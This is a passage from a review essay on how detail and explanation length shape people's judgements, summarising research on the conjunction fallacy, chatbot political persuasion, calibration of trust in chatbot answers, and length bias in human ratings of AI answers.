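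People who seem to commit the conjunction fallacy may have understood the question differently. Tversky and Kahneman examined this mostly with their best-known problem, about a woman called Linda who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That answer would be reasonable if they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

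Different wordings reduced the error somewhat. When the plain option described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of students still rated it as less probable than the feminist bank teller. When other students chose an option to bet on, 56% picked the feminist bank teller. In a medical version, doctors ranked a combination of a common and a rare symptom as more likely than the rare symptom alone in 91% of cases on average. When asked, 60 of 62 doctors said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one. Misreading therefore explains some of the errors but probably not most.

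It's an even poorer explanation of the forecasts, because people who read only about a suspension had no reason to take it to mean a suspension without an invasion of Poland. The other group might have answered the more natural question of how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded. Tversky and Kahneman accept that the answer to this question may have raised the estimates. But in a similar problem about age and heart attacks, people who committed the fallacy gave lower numbers than people who were explicitly asked the conditional question (45% against 59% on average), so they had not simply swapped one question for the other.

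Asking about frequencies helped much more. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the higher number for the combination. When the question was how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% made this error. The error rate fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

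The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that such biases can be "made to disappear" by stating problems in frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* and sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with the wish to overturn the original findings. Gigerenzer is nearly right about the heart attack problem, but a break in diplomatic relations in one particular year is harder to picture as a number of cases out of 100. People can avoid the fallacy, but forecasts and testimony usually present a story rather than a set of counts, which does little to help them.

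### Counting a chatbot's claims

Chatbots that argue about politics also use a lot of detail, but most of it is meant to support a conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the later ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

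Changing someone's mind is different from getting a good rating for an answer. A reader can admire an argument and keep their opinion, and in the neuroscience experiments satisfaction and agreement did not always go together. True and relevant detail is also a good reason to be persuaded, so if people change their opinions more after hearing more facts, that doesn't by itself mean the facts inflated their judgment.

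Each chatbot received one of eight instructions on how to persuade, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, which was only to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers measured "information density" as the number of checkable claims the chatbot made per conversation, not per word, so the name is slightly misleading. They had the language model GPT-4o list these claims, and it found 466,769 in about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the chatbots' messages, and their counts agreed well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87).

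Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). Across all the conditions in the three experiments (combinations of model, training, instruction and personalisation), the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness, or 75% among models with their developers' own chat training. These percentages do not measure how much of its persuasive effect a chatbot would lose if it made no claims.

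They also don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but an instruction to use facts can change a chatbot's tone and arguments as well as its number of claims. The claims are a plausible cause because quite different changes, in instructions and in training, tended to increase the number of claims and persuasion together.

Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instructions with a newer model and counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the difference, though the comparison was not controlled.

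### More persuasion, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had another version of GPT-4o search the web and score the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated strongly with those of the fact-checkers (0.84). It scored 81% of claims above 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

The settings that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. With the instruction to use facts, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Most changes in training showed the same trade-off:

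| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models: a second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: further training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

In the conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points. Chatbots made an average of 22.1 claims in each of these conversations, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate. Across the experiments, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Based on these averages, participants in these conversations read roughly 15 accurate claims and 6 or 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 accurate claims and 1 inaccurate one normally. They had no easy way to tell which claims were accurate.

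False claims were probably a by-product of this and not the reason it worked. Telling one large model to make information up did not make it significantly more persuasive, although this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A chatbot that makes many claims quickly may simply get more of them wrong.

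In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven newer models the same instruction to use facts, in two experiments with 19,145 people, but on average it made no difference to how persuasive the models were. It appeared to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it lowered GPT-4.1's effect on support for a policy from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The prominence of sources and numbers in a conversation was also unrelated to how far people's opinions moved.

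Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was but did not count claims, so their results do not directly contradict the figure of 0.30 points per claim. Without the instruction to use facts, GPT-5 often urged people to take a concrete step such as signing a petition, and conversations with such appeals moved opinions more. The instruction may have replaced a tactic that worked better. Telling chatbots to use facts therefore does not reliably make them more persuasive, even if the number of claims matters.

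### Chatbots against champion debaters

If chatbots persuade by producing many claims, they should be more persuasive than people, who type slowly, but lose that advantage when they have to write as slowly and briefly as people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue about and had about eight hours of paid preparation each. Chatbots still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters.

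The chatbots' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool, and some of the chatbots had to match the length and speed of human messages. Chatbots without these limits beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but chatbots with them tied with the debaters (a difference of 0.0, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

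The limits cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The analysis used a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. When the analysis included both claims and words, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words.

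The comparison with experts therefore also suggests that the amount of information matters, though apparently through the total number of claims rather than their density. Based on average message lengths and numbers of turns, the unrestricted chatbots made about 1.9 claims per 100 words and the restricted ones about 3.4, yet the restricted ones persuaded less. The experiment changed length, speed and number of claims together, so any of these could have contributed. Long, fast messages might, for example, leave people less time to think of objections.

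Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only in the third explanation do people use the number of claims as a cue, as the uninvolved students did in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment with three or nine arguments. The data can't distinguish between the three explanations.

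### Fewer words with the facts left in

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) came closer to separating the effect of facts from the effect of length. They recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory, had them discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it, and measured their belief on a 0–100 scale. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points.

One group talked with a chatbot that was told to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. This cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its claims from 26.2 to 17.7. Belief fell by 13.8 points, so the shorter conversations worked about as well as the longer ones, if not better. In another group, the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned arguments, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

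If each missing claim had reduced persuasion by 0.30 points, as in the political experiments, the brief version would have been about 2.6 points weaker than the standard one. After adjusting for initial belief, Costello and colleagues estimated that it was 2.7 points stronger, with a 95% credible interval from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger. The loss per claim found in politics therefore does not seem to apply to conspiracy theories. Perhaps the brief chatbot left out its weakest claims.

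The comparison without facts is harder to interpret, because that chatbot used stories and appeals to empathy instead, which may themselves have been unhelpful. But the results fit the view that many of these people changed their minds for good reasons. They had given their evidence for a conspiracy theory, and the chatbot gave them relevant evidence against it.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, confirmed that information drove changes in attitudes but found no evidence that it drove actions such as signing petitions or donating to charity. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that passing mentions of a policy in conversations about other topics changed people's views so little partly because they lacked the sustained, dense information of the survey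 experiments.

People seem to be poor at noticing when a persuader's claims are false. In the experiments with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as closely linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot, so many listeners may have felt that false details taught them something.

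## Explanation length and confidence in chatbot answers

An error should be easier to spot in a single short answer than in a fast political conversation. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants read one question and one chatbot answer at a time and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

### Estimating whether a chatbot is right

The two main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States. Each judged answers to 40 questions. Some participants got multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from high school to professional level. Others got trivia questions with answers of a word or two. Few participants could check the exam answers themselves, since people without specialist training get only about 35% of such questions right.

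The answers came from three language models that are now old, and their accuracy is of historical interest only:

| Model | Questions | Right on the selected questions | Right on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 350 exam questions | 55% | 63% |
| PaLM2 | 350 exam questions | 50% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 336 trivia questions | 63% | 85% |

The models did worse on the selected questions because the researchers included more of the questions on which a model was unsure, to get roughly equal numbers of answers at each level of model confidence.

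The researchers measured a model's confidence using the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. For an exam question, they took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. If these were 0.46, 0.23, 0.12 and 0.11, which add up to 0.92, the model's confidence in A would be 0.46 / 0.92 = 0.50. For a trivia question, they had the model answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

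Participants saw an explanation from the model but not these numbers. The explanation came from a separate prompt, which gave the model its own answer and asked it to explain that answer. The prompt didn't mention the model's confidence, so the model produced an explanation supporting the answer whether its confidence was 40% or 95%.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence that a chatbot's answer is right and the model's own confidence in it. Steyvers and colleagues measured it by comparing how far each was from the truth. They sorted the answers into bins by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

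$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in 40 answers, of which 50% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. Someone who gave every GPT-3.5 answer a 55% chance of being right would have no calibration error but couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people and the model tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

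For the 122 participants who read the models' default explanations, both gaps were clear:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error of people | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Discrimination by the model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination by people | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |

People did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. Participants who thought they knew a subject well did no better. With GPT-3.5's answers, their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.600, against 0.579 for other participants, and the data did not favour a real difference.

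On the exam questions, people's calibration error came mostly from overconfidence. The choice of questions may have contributed, since someone used to a chatbot getting 85% of trivia questions right would be overconfident in an experiment where it got only 63%. But this can't explain the result for PaLM2, which was about as accurate on the selected questions as on the full set and still had a large calibration gap.

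As models improve, high confidence in their answers becomes better justified, so the calibration gap may shrink. The discrimination gap is more likely to persist, because better models would not make readers any better at finding the remaining errors.

### What longer explanations added

The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in expressed certainty. Each explanation opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or nearly those words. It was long, short, or consisted of the opening and the answer alone. The median lengths were:

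| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 115 words | 64 words | 95 words |
| Short | 34 words | 24 words | 24 words |
| Opening and answer only | 9 words | 9 words | 9 words |

This makes nine kinds of explanation. Each question appeared about equally often with each kind, so question difficulty can't account for the results.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident after short explanations than after none, and most confident after long ones. They report *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. The factor was above 100 for short explanations against none, and 25 for long against short. Both are strong evidence that confidence rose, but they do not measure how much. The researchers plot the average confidence for each kind of explanation without stating the size of either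 increase.

Long explanations did not improve discrimination, which was 0.54 with them and 0.57 with no explanation. The Bayes factor of 0.23 means that the data were about four times more probable if length made no difference than if it did. Both scores are lower than the score of about 0.59 for default explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the certainty wording without regard to the model's confidence. Many wrong answers therefore began with "I am sure", which misled readers who took it seriously.

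Going from no explanation to a short one adds a reason as well as length, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. A reader might sensibly expect a model that can give a reason to be right more often, although that expectation didn't help in this experiment. Comparing short explanations with long ones is a better test, but they could still differ in quality, as in the cart example. The short "not sure" version of that answer contradicts itself, because it first names velocity and then ends by saying the correct answer is linear momentum. If the instruction to use few words made such errors more common, part of the apparent effect of length is due to quality.

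The chatbot's expressed certainty also strongly affected readers' confidence. Each step up, from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure", raised confidence, with a Bayes factor above 100 for every model.

### Explanations and sources

People have to decide whether to use an answer as well as how confident to be in it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured this decision in a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of pilot participants had answered these questions correctly.

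Participants had help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Its answers were prewritten, and half were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The last column of the table averages over right and wrong answers.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
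|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones when nothing else was there because the questions were ones on which intuition misleads.)

Explanations made people more likely to follow the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. The increase was 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, but the paper reports no significant difference between these increases. Participants' overall accuracy rose slightly. So an explanation that makes people less critical can still leave them better off on average if the chatbot is right often enough, though it harms them on questions the chatbot gets wrong.

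Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, by 10 points when there was no explanation. One obvious reason is that people could check the sources, though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

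Sources also made people more confident in their own final answer, even when Theta was wrong (5.43 versus 4.92 on a seven-point scale). The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. With worse ones, the benefit could disappear while the increase in confidence remained. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experimental evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support an answer poorly. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, compared several ways of explaining a chatbot's response and found that naming sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. Readers can therefore treat the number of sources as a sign of quality without opening any of them.

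Kim and colleagues also found that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, and with only three such questions, agreement may have been lower because those questions were easier.

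### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Many newer chatbots write a long intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Some developers show users the trace and others show a summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces and summaries help people judge answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

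Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. The others also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation that argued for the answer, or one that argued both for and against it.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
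| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their data do not fit this conclusion well. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they helped people tell the two apart about as well as two-sided explanations did.

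In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in the group without explanations to its limited knowledge. But they had recruited people with limited knowledge for all five groups, so this can't explain why the other four had less false trust.

The study is also too small to be conclusive. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of 10 points between two groups. None of the four kinds of explanation changed acceptance of wrong answers by more than 8 points, and the main text reports no significance tests. Two-sided explanations are a sensible idea because they at least give readers a reason to doubt, but this study provides only weak evidence for them.

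People said the trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer in only 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards. Length alone did not make a text seem helpful. Yet people accepted answers with traces almost as often as answers with one-sided explanations, so an explanation can apparently raise acceptance even when some readers don't find it helpful.

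### More detailed and more persuasive explanations

These comparisons mostly tested the effect of having an explanation at all. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, compared shorter explanations with longer ones. Their 124 participants classified short news excerpts as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and could change their answers. One group got a single sentence, about 25 words on average, and the other got three bullet points, about 54 words.

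People changed their classification in 7.5% of cases after a brief explanation and in 19.9% after a detailed one. Among those who initially disagreed with the model, 10 of 68 switched to its label after a brief explanation and 32 of 76 after a detailed one. Because GPT-4o produced the two kinds of explanation in separate runs, it gave 8 of the 60 articles different labels, but leaving those articles out hardly changed the result.

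Wang and colleagues compared the classifications with the usual political leaning of each article's publisher, which is a rough standard. Detailed explanations changed more classifications than brief ones did, but they didn't improve the overall match. After detailed explanations, 14 classifications moved towards the publisher's label and 14 moved away from it. After brief ones, 5 moved each way.

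Unlike Steyvers and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between brief and detailed explanations. Confidence rose by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale after brief explanations and by 0.49 after detailed ones. But Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely the model was to be right, while Wang and colleagues asked how confident they were in their own classification. A person who has just been talked out of an opinion may not feel especially sure of the new one. The three-bullet explanations also contained more reasons than the one-sentence ones, so it is unclear whether people responded to the length or to the reasons.

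In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive explanations were while keeping their length roughly constant. In their preregistered experiment, 320 people each made 20 predictions about either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the relevant facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

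The explanations did not significantly affect how often participants were right (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often participants followed the model. Whether there was an explanation mattered more than how persuasive it was. Reliance was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and somewhat higher with persuasive ones. It tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, whose exaggerated language may have put people off.

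Unchanged accuracy doesn't mean that the explanations were harmless. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and explanations make people follow 2 points more of its right predictions and 5 points more of its wrong ones. Accuracy would then change by

$$0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.1 \text{ points},$$

which no experiment of this size could detect. Something like this may have happened. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, and that people who saw only the prediction were better at sensing when to ignore it.

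Unlike the readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants here had some protection, because they could form their own view from the facts about each person and learned after every decision whether they had been right. The explanations still did not help them.

### The search for a best length

Medium-length explanations might be best if short ones give readers too little to check and long ones overwhelm them. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this from 24 professionals who judged 15 answers to critical-thinking problems. GPT-5 wrote the answers, which were 42 to 150 words long. The researchers planted an error in the conclusion of seven of them but left the reasoning intact.

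| Length of the wrong answer | Estimated chance of catching the error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% |

These results provide very little evidence for a best length. The intervals are wide and overlap, and the gap between medium and long could well be chance. The main weakness is that there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths. Each row therefore rests on two or three problems, and the errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to see. A bigger sample of people would not fix this.

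Friedman and colleagues sorted the answers into thirds by word count afterwards, so they too lacked versions of the same answer at different lengths. They acknowledge that a proper test would fix the lengths in advance and keep the information the same. In every wrong answer, the conclusion contradicted sound reasoning, so the results might not apply when the reasoning itself is wrong, which is more common.

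Other recent findings on length are also correlations. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) studied students who used a chatbot as a tutor and found that each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. Concrete elaboration was associated with higher odds, even among replies of the same length. More confused students may have received longer replies, so the figures don't show that shortening replies would help.

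*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested chatbots that tailored their answers to the user or wrote in a warm tone, and found that answer length did not predict how much people's confidence changed. This is weak evidence against a length effect, because tailoring added only 21 words on average and the experiment did not vary length on its own. Still, the clearest evidence for a length effect comes from a single study that used short, factual questions and old models.

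### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Readers respond to expressions of certainty, so a chatbot could help them by sounding sure only when its confidence is high. Steyvers and colleagues used a simple rule to estimate the effect of doing this. Under the rule, a GPT-3.5 answer should have "not sure" wording if the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" if it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" if it was above 75%. They applied the rule to their existing ratings by keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

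| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's calibration error, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People's calibration error, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Share of the calibration gap closed | 71% | 48% | All |
| People's discrimination, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People's discrimination, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Share of the discrimination gap closed | 65% | 35% | 51% |

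These are large improvements for such a small change, but the figures somewhat overstate the benefit. The researchers chose the cut-offs for each model that gave the best results on the same ratings they then reported. Matching closed a little under 40% of each gap when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, which is probably closer to what a developer could expect without tuning. However, nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording was reliable throughout. People who did might learn to trust the wording more, which would make matching work better than in the simulation.

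A further experiment with 81 people supports the idea that the wording itself was responsible. The models rewrote their default explanations in a less or more certain tone instead of writing new ones, so the argument stayed much the same. With matched wording, discrimination was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2, again well above the default.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge the chatbot's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a reader which other answer is correct. In the exam experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Wording that signals doubt would be more useful outside an experiment, where readers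 can look things up or ask someone.

The remedy also requires a model whose confidence is reliable. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence from word probabilities, which outsiders often can't see. The alternative is to ask the model how sure it is, which has mixed success with current models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, and most of all on hard tasks, where readers most need a warning. Reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates.

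Even a well-calibrated model may not put its uncertainty into words. *MetaFaith* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from calibration and offers a method for matching a model's wording to its internal uncertainty. But a model that accurately expresses its confidence will still mislead people if that confidence is mistaken.

Developers have some reason to care about confident errors, though the penalty from users seems small. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated their trust in chatbot answers with various confidence indicators, then learned whether each answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more when the indicator had shown high confidence than when it had shown low confidence, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Outside an experiment, users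 often never learn that an answer was wrong.

Matching a chatbot's wording to its confidence also leaves the effect of length in place. The rule that Steyvers and colleagues tested did not depend on explanation length, so a chatbot that followed it could say it was unsure and then make the reader more confident again with a 115-word explanation. Shortening the explanation when the chatbot's confidence is low might help, but they did not test that combination.

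## Ratings of right and wrong answers in programming, medicine and general knowledge

The readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues only judged whether a single answer was right. People who compare two full answers, or rate an answer's overall quality, can also prefer the longer one because it is more complete. To tell whether length has inflated their judgement, researchers therefore need to know which answers were correct and what the extra words added.

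### Planted errors in long and short answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied length and errors separately. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had the language model GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each. Some were correct, some had factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major ones were more obvious. For example, one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The researchers checked all the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit the instructions.

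The raters were 377 Mechanical Turk workers, who made 5,280 comparisons between two answers to the same question, and 20 "experts", who made 200. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were well educated but not specialists in the topics.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which everyone starts at 1000 and gains points by winning. If one answer's rating is $d$ points above another's, its expected share of wins, with ties counted as half a win, is

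$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
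| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means they would prefer the long answer about 58% of the time. The experts would prefer the short correct answer about 69% of the time.

On average, halving an answer's length lowered the crowd's rating of it by about 90 points, while several major errors lowered it by only about 50. The experts' ratings fell more for major errors (about 230 points) than for shortness (about 150). Their penalty for shortness was still larger than the crowd's, although Wu and Aji describe the experts as the judges least biased towards length. The experts' ratings are much less certain, however, because they come from so few comparisons.

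Raters who preferred the longer answer were not necessarily mistaken. A hundred words on stress can contain more good advice than fifty, and Wu and Aji point out that the scoring criteria included level of detail. A second round of ratings is a better test because raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and extra advice should not have counted towards accuracy.

| Rated on accuracy alone | Crowd | Experts |
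|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1056 | 1180 |
| Correct, 50 words | 963 | 1040 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 955 | 787 |

Both groups rated the long correct answers as more accurate than the short correct ones, although neither kind contained planted errors. Completeness can't justify a difference in accuracy ratings, so this difference is better evidence of inflation than the overall preferences are. The crowd also rated short correct answers and short answers with major errors as almost equally accurate.

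Some of the crowd workers may hardly have read the answers. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but they didn't have to check facts, and their choices agreed only slightly with the experts'. An inattentive rater can miss errors but still be influenced by length, which is visible at a glance. The crowd's results may therefore reflect hurried rating more than what people believe after reading carefully.

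### Programming answers that users could test

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, with human answers from the site. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They judged that 52% of its answers contained incorrect information, a rate that is now out of date, and that 77% were wordy. Their standard for correctness was strict, since a single misused technical term was enough to fail an answer.

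Much of the extra length was of little use. Among the wordy answers, 46% repeated information, 33% included unnecessary background and 22% contained something irrelevant to the question.

Only 12 programmers took part in the user study, rating 56 pairs of answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They also failed to recognise wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time. The programmers still preferred the human answer in about two thirds of cases, although people often cite these figures as evidence that users fall for long, polished answers. The programmers also rated the human answers as more correct (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5), more concise and more useful.

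The 77% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It describes only about 20 choices from 56 pairs, and it can't show whether errors put users off unless it is compared with the share of wrong answers among all the ChatGPT answers they saw. If that share was also about 77%, errors made no difference to their preferences. If it was higher, users tended to avoid wrong answers.

Kabir and colleagues did not vary length, so the study can't show how much it mattered. The programmers rated ChatGPT's wordier answers about as comprehensive as the human ones (3.98 and 3.89). In interviews, though, 7 of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and easy-to-read explanations had led them to believe wrong answers. People don't always know why they believed something, and these explanations differed from the human ones in tone and structure as well as length.

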